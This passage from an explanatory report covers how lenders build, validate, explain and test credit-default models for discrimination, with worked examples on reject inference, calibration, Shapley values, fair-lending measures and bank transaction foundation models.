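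Developers also decide whom to leave out. Zhao and Cochran started with 750,266 people who had opened a credit account and kept 424,546. Most of those they dropped lacked six months of history in a main bank account. Zhao and Cochran acknowledge that the remaining sample leaned towards people with higher incomes and good credit scores. Their table listing the number of people excluded for each reason is a good example of what to record, because it shows a validator which applicants are barely represented in the model's data.

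Developers usually compare versions of a model by the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, or AUC, which measures how well a model ranks people by risk. For every possible cutoff, the curve plots the share of defaulters the lender would decline against the share of borrowers who repaid that it would also decline. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher estimated risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. At 0.80, the model ranks 80 out of 100 such pairs correctly.

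### The applicants the lender declined

The lender doesn't know whether the people it declined would have repaid, so a new model can misjudge risk. Suppose the old scorecard declined almost everyone with two recent missed payments, except for a few people with very high incomes. Most of those few repaid. A model trained on accepted loans could then treat missed payments as harmless and approve many applicants who have them but earn ordinary incomes.

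Reject inference methods estimate how declined applicants would have repaid. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) could check several of these methods in *Fighting Sampling Bias* because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 applications for small loans in Spain at random. Of these borrowers, 66% fell behind for at least three months in a row, compared with 39% of those Monedo had accepted in the usual way.

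A model trained only on accepted borrowers had an AUC of 0.798 on the random group. The AUC fell to 0.668 when the researchers assumed that every declined applicant would have defaulted. With their own method, it was 0.817. They assigned outcomes only to declined applicants whose estimates were clearly high or low, added those applicants to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process.

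The choice of test data mattered more. When Kozodoi and colleagues tested a model only on accepted borrowers, their estimate of its AUC was typically off by 0.12, and such tests make a model look better than it is. When they included declined applicants with assumed outcomes, the typical error fell to 0.01. Monedo's default rates are extreme, so a mainstream lender should expect smaller effects. In the researchers' simulations, their training method helped only when the lender accepted fewer than about 20% of applicants. The hypothetical lender accepts more than half, so its developers could reasonably train on accepted loans alone, as long as they remember that their test results probably overstate the model's performance.

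If underwriters decline people for reasons that appear nowhere in the data, such as an unconvincing phone call, developers cannot reconstruct why those people's outcomes are missing. The lender can reduce this problem by making underwriters record their reasons in a form that developers can use.

The cleanest solution is to approve some applicants at random, as Monedo did. Suppose the lender approves 500 of the 35,000 people it would decline, and 25% of the 500 default. The 125 defaults cancel the profit on about 1,440 repaid loans. The other 375 loans earn a profit, so the experiment costs the profit on roughly 1,060 loans. That may be a fair price for learning whom the lender wrongly turns away, but the lender would be lending to people it expects to struggle, and a default harms them too. A cheaper option is to buy credit bureau records showing how declined applicants repaid loans from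 other lenders, though these leave out anyone whom every lender refused.

### Choosing and limiting the algorithm

Logistic regression, the usual method behind scorecards, gives each input a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. It had become the industry standard by the 1990s, partly because people could interpret the weights and regulators accepted the scorecards, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026). Boosted trees can find combinations of inputs that nobody thought to specify, but they need enough examples. In *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark of public datasets on loan defaults, logistic regression was slightly ahead on average when models had fewer than 300 known outcomes to learn from. Boosted trees did better with more, and the lender has tens of thousands.

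Developers also choose settings such as the number and depth of the trees, usually by trying many combinations. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, tried 625 combinations for most of his models. Developers should record every attempt, because the best of 625 results is partly due to luck.

Boosted trees can also learn relationships that make no sense. If a few borrowers with debts of 45% of their income happened to repay, the model might treat borrowers at that level as safer than those with debts of 40%. Developers can prevent this with a monotonicity constraint, which keeps the estimated risk from falling as debt rises. During training, the program discards any split in a tree that would break the rule.

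Koklev measured how much such constraints worsen predictions, using five public datasets and three boosting programs. On the largest dataset, with 829,347 training loans from the US platform Lending Club, constraining three of the eight inputs reduced AUC by about 0.1%. The largest drop, 2.4% on average, was on a set of 7,352 Polish companies, where he constrained 41 of 64 inputs. On the same data, the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a model's estimates and what happened, got 12.9% worse, so developers who look only at AUC could miss most of the damage.

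For a lender with plenty of data, the constraints reduce accuracy only slightly, and they let underwriters predict which way an estimate should move when an input changes. The model is still too large to read, so reviewers need the explanation methods that validators use. Developers decide which inputs to constrain, and in which direction. Koklev relied on economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. He also checked how each input was coded, since a field might use 1 for the best repayment record and 5 for the worst. A validator can dispute his list of inputs, directions and reasons line by line.

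### Testing on a later period

Developers can test a model on loans randomly set aside from the training period, but the lender will use the model on future applicants. Out-of-time testing, which uses loans granted after the training period, comes closer to this use. For example, developers who start work in December 2026 know the 12-month outcomes of loans granted up to November 2025. They could train on loans from 2022 and 2023 and test on loans from 2025. They would leave out 2024 because a lender launching the model in January 2025 would not yet have known the 12-month outcomes of those loans.

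Brunholm and colleagues developed three models on Nykredit data up to 2019 and tested them on 177,338 borrowers from 2021 to 2024. Each model's AUC was a little under 0.01 lower than in the earlier test, and their ranking did not change. This is reassuring because interest rates and prices rose sharply in those years. Zhao and Cochran's test was weaker. The pandemic interrupted their data, so they tested on July 2018, November 2018 and March 2019, which they held out from the same 12 months they used for training. They acknowledge that this design tends to give better results than testing on a period after the training data.

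Developers need judgement to choose the test period, because a test on calm years shows little about how the model would perform in a recession. They also have to avoid reusing that period. If they adjust the model after seeing the results and test it again on the same later loans, those loans have become part of the development data. The record should give the dates and the number of times anyone ran the test.

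### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its estimates match actual default rates, so about 6% of the applicants with an estimate of 6% go on to default. AUC cannot measure this because it depends only on the order of the estimates. In the following example, the model's estimates are all half of what they should be.

| Group | Loans | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
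|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 700 | 1% | 2% | 7 | 14 |
| Middle | 200 | 6% | 12% | 12 | 24 |
| High risk | 100 | 15% | 30% | 15 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 3.4% | 6.8% | 34 | 68 |

The groups are in the right order, and the AUC is a respectable 0.79. But the lender breaks even at a default rate of 8%, so it approves the middle group, whose estimated rate is 6%. Of those 200 borrowers, 176 repay and 24 default. The defaults cancel the profit on 276 repaid loans, so the lender's net loss equals the profit on 100 repaid loans. If the developers doubled every estimate, the AUC would stay the same, but the lender would decline the middle group.

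A model's estimates of default risk are often too high or too low overall. The economy may have changed since the training period, or developers may have added extra defaulters to the training data so that the model had enough to learn from. Developers usually correct the estimates using recent outcomes. They have to judge whether those outcomes are a good guide, because a correction based on two good years will make the estimates too low in a bad one. They record the correction separately from the model so that a validator can test each one.

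### Comparison with the existing scorecard

The new model should beat the scorecard by enough to justify the extra work of overseeing it. Before comparing the two, developers refit the scorecard on the same recent data, because otherwise some of the new model's advantage may come from newer data rather than a better method.

A 2015 benchmark of 41 methods found that combinations of models beat traditional models by 3 to 5 points of AUC (0.03 to 0.05), according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring*. More recent comparisons on larger sets of real borrowers show smaller gains. XGBoost, in the table, is a widely used program for gradient boosting.

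| Study | Borrowers in the test | Older method's AUC | Newer method's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and Cochran | 107,789 new US accounts, 2018–19 | Logistic regression, 0.8653 | XGBoost, 0.8831 |
| Brunholm and colleagues | 177,338 existing Danish borrowers, 2021–24 | Logistic regression, 0.8823 | XGBoost, 0.8852 |
| Brunholm and colleagues | The same borrowers | Logistic regression, 0.8823 | Logistic regression on daily account data, 0.8901 |

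Small differences in AUC can still matter to a lender. In Zhao and Cochran's simulation, a lender that approved everyone with an estimated risk below 3% would approve 65.2% of applicants with logistic regression and 2.5 percentage points more with XGBoost. With XGBoost, it would also approve at least 9% fewer people who went on to default. At higher cutoffs, which a subprime lender might use, the gain in approvals shrank or disappeared, though XGBoost screened out even more defaulters. The study covers only people who obtained credit somewhere, and JP Morgan Chase and Capital One paid for it.

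The Danish results suggest that better data can be an alternative to a more complex algorithm. Brunholm and colleagues gave their version of logistic regression the full daily path of each customer's balances and credit limits. It performed at least as well as XGBoost, though the difference was not statistically significant. When they gave the same model only month-end figures, it performed about as well as ordinary logistic regression, so the gain came mostly from the daily data. The comparison slightly favors their model, because XGBoost had only monthly averages. Still, a lender worried about overseeing boosted trees might try improving its inputs first.

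The lender's developers would also list the applicants on whom the two models disagree. They can check outcomes for people whom the scorecard approved and the new model would decline, but they have no outcomes for people whom the scorecard declined and the new model would approve. A committee needs to see both groups to decide how much of the predicted gain to believe.

### A trial run beside the live system

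Before launch, engineers can send every live application to both the new model and the existing scorecard, while the scorecard continues to make the decisions. This trial can reveal faults that don't appear in historical data. For example, 3% of past applicants may have lacked a credit bureau record, but 12% may lack one in the live system because the connection to the bureau sometimes times out. If the new model treats a missing record as a good sign, launching it without the trial would have led the lender to approve many applicants by mistake.

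Developers can simulate some of these faults in advance. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) at the financial technology firm Revolut removed the most recent events from customers' histories to imitate delays in the live data. Fraud detection got worse by no more than 0.2%, and credit scoring by no more than 0.9%.

The owner and developers decide how long the trial lasts and what size of difference would stop the launch, ideally before they see any results. They log each discrepancy and its cause. A trial of a few weeks cannot show whether the new model predicts defaults better, since hardly anyone will have defaulted. But it lets underwriters read a sample of the files on which the two models disagree and raise objections before the launch, when changes are easier to make.

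### Models trained on customers' transactions

Some firms with tens of millions of customers have trained their own foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks. A transaction foundation model works with a customer's individual payments, whereas most lenders reduce those payments to summary figures, such as average monthly spending, before a model uses them.

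At Nubank, Braithwaite and colleagues turned each payment into a short code for its size, direction, date and description. They first trained a model to predict what comes next in a customer's history. The model has 330 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They then trained it together with a second network, which handles 291 conventional inputs including credit bureau scores, to predict default. This stage used 203 million examples, each covering one customer at one date, so the same person can appear many times.

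On 2 million examples from a different period, the combined model's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of the gradient boosting model Nubank had been using. An increase of that size would raise an AUC of 0.80 to 0.81. The researchers describe the gain as three times what usually justifies a launch, and it persisted over the following six months. In a smaller experiment, a model that used only payments did worse than one that used only conventional inputs, so payments were useful as an addition to those inputs but not as a replacement.

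Nubank now uses the model for all its customers in one market, more than 100 million people. The model scores them once a day to help set credit limits. Because outcomes take months to appear, the bank did not run a live controlled trial of every version. The researchers report a 32% improvement in an internal measure that stands in for long-term results, but outsiders would need to know what the measure is to interpret that figure.

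Revolut trained its model, PRAGMA, on 24 billion events, including payments, app use, trading and messages, from 26 million users in 111 countries. The largest version has a billion parameters. Developers hid parts of each customer's history and trained the model to fill them in, then adjusted it slightly for each of six tasks. In credit scoring, the largest version had a 12.4% higher AUC than Revolut's earlier model. It also caught 64.7% more external fraud, with fewer false alarms among its alerts.

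Ostroukhov and colleagues published only relative figures because they consider the absolute ones commercially sensitive. An AUC cannot exceed 1, so the earlier credit model's AUC must have been below 0.89. If it was far lower, much of the gain came from replacing a weak model. All the tests were offline, on past data. The researchers also reported that PRAGMA scored 47.1% worse than the existing system on money laundering. PRAGMA handles each customer's history separately, but money laundering often shows up in the links between accounts. They had not fully adapted the model to this task, so the comparison may exaggerate the gap.

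Payment companies need models that can score a purchase while the customer waits. Visa's model, TREASURE, has only three layers, which keeps it fast enough for live payments. *TransactionGPT* (2025), which describes another model for payment data, also lists strict limits on response time among its main requirements. *CADENCE* (2026), a paper on forecasting businesses' cash flow, reports that Visa trained TREASURE on six billion card transactions. According to *TREASURE* (2025), the company used 24 months of data for training, the next month for choosing settings and the final month for testing. A single month is a short test for data with strong seasonal patterns.

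The Nubank and Revolut papers do not describe any independent validation. The Nubank paper also does not report calibration or whether the model works equally well for different groups of customers. Both firms may have done this work without publishing it. Outsiders currently have good evidence that these models rank customers well, but very little evidence that anyone independent has challenged them.

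Sharing one model across several tasks creates a further risk. The Federal Reserve asks banks to consider aggregate risk, which arises when several models rely on the same data, assumptions or methods. If a change in the format of salary payments caused errors in a shared model, those errors could distort credit decisions and fraud alerts on the same day. Validators would therefore need to examine the shared part as a model in its own right, as well as each task built on it.

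### Building or buying

A firm that builds a model has the model's code, its training data and a record of rejected versions, so validators can rerun any step. With a bought model, they may have to work from its outputs and whatever the supplier discloses.

A purchased credit score can be as accurate as a simple model built in-house. In Zhao and Cochran's study, a conventional off-the-shelf credit score had an AUC of 0.8662, and their own logistic regression on detailed bureau data had 0.8653. XGBoost was clearly better on the same bureau data. A lender therefore gains little from building an ordinary scorecard with data the score's supplier already has. It gains more if it can manage machine learning or has useful data of its own.

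Small lenders also have less data for testing models. On a dataset with 300 borrowers in the test set, Koklev estimated that constraints reduced one boosting program's AUC by 1.1%, but the plausible range ran from a gain of 1.0% to a loss of 3.2%. A lender with 300 test loans would have similar trouble telling whether its own model was better than a bought one. Zhao and Cochran note that smaller lenders may prefer traditional credit scores because these have been tested on large, representative populations.

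Computing is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. One full training run at Nubank took 8 specialised chips a week, or about 1,340 chip-hours. Scoring every customer takes 60 chips about five hours a day, so five days of scoring use more computing than the training run. Skilled people probably cost more, since a firm that hires modellers also needs others who can challenge them. Building in-house also makes the firm dependent on its staff. If the only person who understands the model leaves, the firm may be in much the same position as if a supplier had withdrawn its product.

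Buying a model has its own risks, because the supplier can change it, raise its price or stop supporting it. If most lenders in a market buy the same score, they may all turn down someone it wrongly rates as risky.

Firms can also combine the two approaches. A lender can give its own past loans as examples to TabPFN-3, a model that outsiders have already trained for data in tables. TabPFN-3 beat logistic regression on all 14 loan-default datasets in *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026). But when Nubank tried general language models in place of its own, they did slightly worse, partly because they could take in fewer of each customer's payments, and they took up to nine times as long to train.

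A simpler way of combining data may suit a small lender best. When Zhao and Cochran used logistic regression to add bank account data to a bought credit score, approvals at the 3% cutoff rose by 1.0 percentage point, compared with 0.4 points when they used machine learning on the same inputs.

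## Independent validation before a model is approved

When a lender's developers finish a gradient boosting model, they give the validators the code, the training data, the test results and a list of known weaknesses. The validators try to find out where the model fails before customers do. They usually start with its purpose and data, because later tests are wasted if the model predicts the wrong thing or was trained on bad data.

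### Purpose, data and a rebuilt result

A validator reads the statement of purpose and asks how staff will use the estimates. The lender's model predicts default within 12 months. If the head of personal loans also plans to use it for five-year loans, the validator asks for separate evidence on those loans or recommends excluding them.

She then picks past applications at random and traces each input back to its original record. If 2% of records contain a certain error, a sample of 50 has a 36% chance of missing it, and a sample of 150 has a 5% chance.

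Next she reruns the developers' code on the raw data. Her results may not match theirs exactly, because training often involves some randomness. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 XGBoost models on data from 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random seed, the number that sets a program's random choices. The AUC ranged from 0.774 to 0.781. On similar data, she needn't worry if her AUC is 0.003 below the developers' figure, but a gap of 0.03 suggests that they used data or settings missing from the file.

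In a stricter check, the validator writes new code from the documentation alone. If the result isn't close to the original, either the documentation is incomplete or the code does something nobody wrote down. Developers are already building AI agents for some of this work, according to *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (2026).

### A challenger model

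The validator then builds a challenger model, a second model for the same task, for comparison. The challenger is often simple and takes a few days to build. If it performs as well as the developers' model, the lender has little reason to accept the extra complexity, and if it performs much better, the developers missed something.

According to *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), combinations of decision trees beat every neural network tested on credit data. A validator who receives a neural network trained on ordinary credit application data should therefore ask why the developers didn't use trees.

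The individual cases on which the two models disagree are often more informative than the overall comparison. The validator might pull the 100 files on which they differ most and find that the developers' model treats a blank employment field as a sign of low risk. But the challenger was trained on the same accepted loans, so it may well make the same mistakes about people the lender used to decline.

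### Groups of applicants on whom the model fails

A model can have a good overall AUC and still give badly wrong estimates for one group of borrowers. To find such groups, the validator can train a small decision tree to predict the model's errors and look at the branches where defaults most exceed the estimates. If she checks 200 groups with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time, about ten will look bad by chance. So she confirms her findings on loans she set aside before the search.

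Suppose she finds one group that fails both times, people with less than two years of credit history. The test data include 1,500 loans to this group. The model predicted that 5% would default, but 9% did. The lender breaks even at 8%, so it loses money on these loans.

### Disturbed inputs and the live system

Boosted trees split inputs at thresholds, so a small change in an input can produce a sudden jump in the estimated default risk. An applicant with an income of £29,900 might get an estimate of 8.5%, and one with £30,000 might get 7.6%. The validator changes each input by about its typical error and counts the decisions that flip. If stated incomes are typically off by 5%, and a 5% change flips 2% of decisions, a lender with 100,000 applications a year decides 2,000 of them partly on errors in stated income.

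Disturbance tests on data from calm periods can be too reassuring. *Conditional Adversarial Fragility in Financial Machine Learning under Macroeconomic Stress* (2025) tested default models on deliberately manipulated inputs. The rise in missed defaults was nearly three times as large in economic stress as in normal conditions, although headline measures such as AUC could still look acceptable. A validator with data from a recession should repeat the tests on it.

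She also runs a set of applications through the live system and compares its estimates with those from the development code. Trading firms need a similar check on the software that simulates how a strategy would have performed on past prices. According to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026), firms validate the strategy but not the simulator, even though a different simulator can change the results managers use to decide how much to invest.

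### Approval, limits or refusal

The validator can recommend approval, approval with limits, or refusal. Refusal is right if the failing group makes up a large part of the business, or if faults in the data make the test results meaningless. Here the group accounts for 3,000 of the 55,000 approvals a year, so approval with limits is more sensible.

The committee could use the model only for applicants with at least two years of credit history and send the 3,000 with shorter histories to underwriters. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 1,500 hours, nearly one full-time job. They would help only if underwriters could find relevant information in the files that the model doesn't use. The committee could instead apply a post-model adjustment, multiplying the group's estimates by 1.8 (9% divided by 5%). The lender would then decline anyone in the group whose original estimate was above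 about 4.4%.

Either way, engineers should build the limit into the software that routes applications, because a limit that exists only in a document depends on staff remembering it. The committee should also set a date to review the limit and state what evidence would justify lifting it, such as 12-month outcomes on 1,000 loans scored by a corrected model.

### Shapley values worked out by hand

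Validators also need to know why a credit model gives a particular estimate. So do applicants, since US lenders must give those they decline the principal reasons. The usual approach is to calculate Shapley values, which use a method from game theory to work out how much each input contributed to the estimate.

Suppose a model uses only missed payments and debt, and gives these estimates:

| Missed payments | Debt as a share of income | Estimated default risk |
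|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 4% |
| Two | 20% | 8% |
| None | 45% | 6% |
| Two | 45% | 16% |

An applicant with two missed payments and debts of 45% got 16%, while a reference applicant with no missed payments and debts of 20% got 4%. To explain the 12-point difference, the lender has to divide it between the two inputs, missed payments and debts.

Start with the reference applicant and change one input at a time. If missed payments change first, the risk rises from 4% to 8%, so they account for 4 points. Changing the debt then raises it from 8% to 16%, another 8 points. In the opposite order, debt accounts for 2 points (4% to 6%) and missed payments for 10 (6% to 16%). The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

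- Missed payments: (4 + 10) ÷ 2 = 7 points
- Debt: (8 + 2) ÷ 2 = 5 points

The two values add up to the full 12 points. The order matters because the inputs interact: debt is more dangerous for someone who has already missed payments. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every possible order. This involves over a million combinations for just 20 inputs, so programs such as SHAP, the most common tool, use shortcuts.

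The answer also depends on the reference applicant. For the same applicant and model, if the reference has no missed payments but debts of 45%, the gap is 10 points and missed payments account for all of it, so debt no longer appears in the explanation.

*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) shows, using simulated credit records, that the main reason for a low score can depend on the comparison group. One declined applicant had a recent serious missed payment and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. When the applicant was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, the missed payment was the main reason for the lower score. When the comparison was with people who had passed despite similar repayment problems, and who used 27% of their credit on average, the main reason was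 credit use. The official US commentary describes comparisons both with people at or just above the pass mark and with all applicants, so validators should ask why the lender chose its comparison group.

Shapley values can also leave out the most useful reason. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives an example in which a short credit history and heavy credit use together add 4 points to a risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points each to credit history and credit use, so a notice with two reasons names missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would remove 4 points, more than correcting either named factor. If the lender had recorded the credit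 use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

### Tests of explanation tools

In 2022, FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford published a test of explanation tools on realistic credit models. The updated version, *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023), describes how seven companies and the research team applied their tools to the same models, which ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. The data came from a representative sample of US consumers between 2009 and 2017.

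One study tested tools that identify which inputs led a model to reject an applicant. The researchers improved the inputs each tool named and measured how far the estimated risk fell. They compared this with the effect of improving randomly chosen inputs and closely correlated ones. Some tools clearly beat both comparisons, but others did no better than random choice. The gap between the best and worst tools was wider on complex models, and no tool was best at every task.

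The good tools largely agreed with one another once the researchers grouped related inputs. One tool might identify a mortgage payment 30 days late as the reason and another a payment 60 days late, but both are mortgage arrears. The test was limited because nobody knew the true causes of default, and the researchers couldn't check the reasons as an applicant would read them because the credit bureau had hidden the names of some inputs. The tools have also changed since 2022. A validator can still run the same comparison with random inputs on her own model, and a tool that fails it is not worth using.

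*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites an experiment that compared six explanation methods on four benchmarks. The median correlation between the methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Some of this disagreement may come from different settings. Before concluding that a tool is faulty, validators should check that both tools explain the same output, group the inputs in the same way and use the same reference.

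Results on stability are mixed. Across Lin and Wang's 100 models, some inputs kept much the same rank, and the stability of an input's rank depended on its importance. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), researchers sorted one numerical input into bands, much as a lender might replace exact income with income ranges. The size of the Shapley values changed a lot for up to 94% of cases whose predicted class stayed the same, but the ranking of inputs barely changed. This is somewhat reassuring for a lender that uses the ranking only to choose the top few reasons, but a lender that tracks the size of each contribution should expect jumps whenever developers recode an input.

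LIME, another popular tool, makes many slightly altered copies of an applicant's data and fits a simple formula to the model's estimates for them. Its explanations vary between runs because the copies are random. In the same experiment, rerunning LIME changed the ranking more than recoding the input did.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that made identical yes-or-no predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of the pairs, the correlation between the SHAP rankings was below 0.5. Models of the same type mostly agreed, while tree models and linear models often did not. This disagreement does not necessarily mean that SHAP is inaccurate, because two models can reach the same decision in different ways, and both explanations can then be accurate. The finding matters more for applicants, because the reason they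 receive depends partly on which type of model the lender chose.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that three standard measures of faithfulness, meaning how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model adds a penalty if an applicant has either of two faults, and the applicant has both, but an explanation names only one. If a validator removes the unnamed fault, the penalty remains, so the explanation looks complete. If she instead removes the named fault, the penalty also remains, so the explanation looks irrelevant. Validators therefore have to choose a test that suits the explanation's purpose and record why they chose it.

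SHAP and LIME query the model with artificial applicants, and *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* cites research showing that someone can deliberately deceive these tools by building a model that behaves differently on those cases. Validators should therefore run the tools themselves on the code that will go live, rather than rely on the developers' charts.

### Interpretable models or explanations afterwards

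Because of these weaknesses, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that firms should make high-stakes decisions only with models that people can understand directly. One such model is the generalised additive model, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results. A validator can plot the curve for debt and challenge it. The order of the inputs also does not matter, because a given level of debt contributes the same amount to the sum whether or not the applicant has missed payments.

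The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) warns that they may not predict well enough. The 2.5-point gain in approvals from Zhao and Cochran's simulation would mean 2,500 more loans a year at the hypothetical lender. Interpretable models can also become unreadable. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) points out that rule lists, trees and additive models get harder to follow as they grow, and few people will study 100 separate curves. Finally, Blattner and Spiess showed that good tools can identify important drivers of even complex models.

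However, the accuracy gap is often small. For the Danish borrowers in the previous section, it was 0.003 of AUC even with logistic regression, one of the simplest interpretable models. Hybrid methods may narrow the gap further. *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* describes one that uses small decision trees to find useful rules and adds them to a logistic regression as extra terms. Post-hoc explanations, which are produced after training, may also be least reliable where lenders need them. According to research cited in *How Simple Can It Get?*, they become less stable in credit scoring as one outcome becomes rarer, and defaults are rare at most lenders.

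Much of the disagreement depends on how much accuracy a particular lender would lose by using an interpretable model, which its validators can measure. If the challenger is a good interpretable model, they can convert the gap between it and the developers' model into extra approvals and defaults, then compare these with the cost of the extra checking. For loans, where applicants are entitled to reasons, lenders should use the complex model only if its gains justify that checking. Accuracy probably matters more in fraud detection, where a bank can often reverse a wrongly blocked payment with a phone call.

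### Testing for discrimination

Validators, or a separate fair lending team, also test whether a model disadvantages certain groups. US law prohibits disparate treatment, or basing credit decisions on characteristics such as race or sex. Courts have also read it as prohibiting disparate impact, where a neutral rule disadvantages a group without a good business reason.

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, suppliers and regulators about how this works in practice. Teams usually begin with the inputs. Some sort them into green, yellow and red lists, with red for inputs that developers may not use. Teams then test the results of the riskiest models, such as those that approve loans.

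One common measure is the adverse impact ratio. If a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 48% of Black applicants, the ratio is 48 ÷ 60 = 0.80. Another is the standardised mean difference, the gap between two groups' average estimates divided by the standard deviation of all estimates. If the averages are 5% and 7% and the standard deviation is 4 percentage points, the standardised difference is 0.5.

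Lenders are wary of collecting applicants' race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses, and errors in those estimates carry over into the measured gaps between groups. Interviewees also complained that regulators had never specified which measure to use or how large a gap is too large. One institution considered a model low-risk if its predicted default rates for each group were no worse than the group's past rates. This is a weak test, because past rates can reflect earlier discrimination, and they leave out everyone the lender declined.

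If the team finds a gap, it looks for a less discriminatory algorithm, one that serves the business purpose about as well with a smaller gap. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024) explains why such models often exist: developers can usually produce many equally accurate models, and some happen to have smaller gaps than others. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) lists three definitions of "about as well" that firms use:

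- performance within one or two percentage points of the original model
- performance within the original model's margin of error
- performance better than an earlier version of the firm's model

Most interviewees who described a search for fairer models said their firms remove one input at a time and retrain. This is probably a poor method, because when Blattner and Spiess removed the few inputs that contributed most to the gaps, fairness hardly improved and predictions got much worse. Automated methods that include fairness in the training goal gave better combinations of fairness and accuracy. A few firms train thousands of candidate models and choose the fairest of those that perform within 1–2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes searching across model types as well, using mortgage lending as its example.

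Critics object that a search for less discriminatory models could go on forever. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, offer a rule for stopping. After each new model, the developer calculates an upper limit on how much one more is likely to reduce the gap between groups, and stops when the benefit would be worth less than the cost of training. In their tests on credit and housing data, after about 60 models each extra one reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. Most lenders can afford to train that many. The result applies only to retraining with the same method, so it doesn't rule out larger improvements from new data or different inputs.

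The harder obstacles are inside the firm. To avoid disparate treatment, many lenders don't show developers data on race or the test results. One engineer said developers would be told to change a model but not what was wrong with it. Executives can also reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk. Some modellers resisted even tiny losses of accuracy, though one interviewee pointed out that firms let models get 2.5% or 5% worse before retraining them. However, a model that starts out less accurate will also reach the retraining limit sooner.

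Lenders now face less legal pressure to test their models for discrimination. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) finalized a rule ending its use of disparate impact under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law on credit discrimination. The rule took effect on 21 July. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB's Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* (2026) reports that written arguments in a first lawsuit against it run until 12 January 2027, and Legal 500's *Fair Lending Groups Challenge CFPB's Regulation B Amendments* (2026) reports a second suit, filed in October. The rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. In interviews that Black and colleagues did before the rule, participants said that firms test mainly because examiners expect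 it, so some lenders will probably test less.

### Bought models without code or data

If a lender buys a model whose supplier keeps the code and data secret, the validator can't rebuild the model but can test its behaviour. She sends the supplier a file of past applications, with the information as it stood on the application date, and compares the returned scores with what happened to the loans. The loans should have been granted after the supplier finished training the model, because the training data may have included credit bureau records of the same borrowers.

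A validator can build a challenger model on the same applicants, look for groups on which the purchased score fails, and submit artificial applications that differ in one input. For example, if raising an applicant's income increases the estimated risk, she asks the supplier to explain why. She also asks which borrowers the supplier trained the score on and when. A score developed on US credit card customers may do badly on British car loans.

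Validators will still be unable to find some faults, such as a legally risky input hidden among hundreds of others. The committee can compensate with tighter limits, such as a cap on loan size for the first year. Many banks also adjust the models they buy, for instance by changing the cutoff for certain products. Under the Federal Reserve's guidance, banks should document, justify and evaluate these adjustments.

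### What validators add, and what limits them

Tests on past loans cover only what somebody thought to check. An experienced validator may remember that lenders let many borrowers pause payments during the pandemic, so some people who were in serious trouble appear in the records as good payers. She may know that a large local employer plans to close next year. She can also question whether the lender should make a certain type of loan at all, which can't be determined by measuring a model's accuracy.

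Few people have both this experience and the technical skill. In *Validating Models Under SR 26-2*, the consultancy Ankura suggests that banks with limited staff may need outside validators. They can bring in skills the bank lacks, but a firm that hopes for repeat business may be reluctant to recommend rejecting a model.

A validator may face pressure from a business head who has already announced the launch date. In the interviews on fair lending, testers described constant conflict with modellers and executives over small losses of performance, which gives some idea of this pressure. A committee can reduce it by asking for the validator's written recommendation before hearing from the business, and by recording its reasons whenever it overrules the validator.

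Validators also depend on the developers' evidence. If they test a model only on the data, periods and groups the developers chose, they will probably miss what the developers missed. The lender can ask its data team to hold back a set of loans that developers never see, and let validators draw their own samples from the raw records.

A validation report that lists no faults can mean that the model is good or that the validator is weak. A firm can get some idea of which by having two validators examine its most important models separately. Suppose each finds ten faults in a model, and five are the same. The second validator found half of the first one's faults, so she probably finds about half of all faults, which suggests a total of about 20. Together they have found 15, so around five remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both validators will tend to find the easy faults.

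## Monitoring a model after it goes live

When the lender's committee approves the gradient boosting model, the validation evidence is already about a year old, because it took that long to see whether borrowers would repay the last test loans. From then on, the lender uses the model to decide on applicants it was never tested on, and the model's estimates can get worse even if the code doesn't change.

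### Why a validated model fails later

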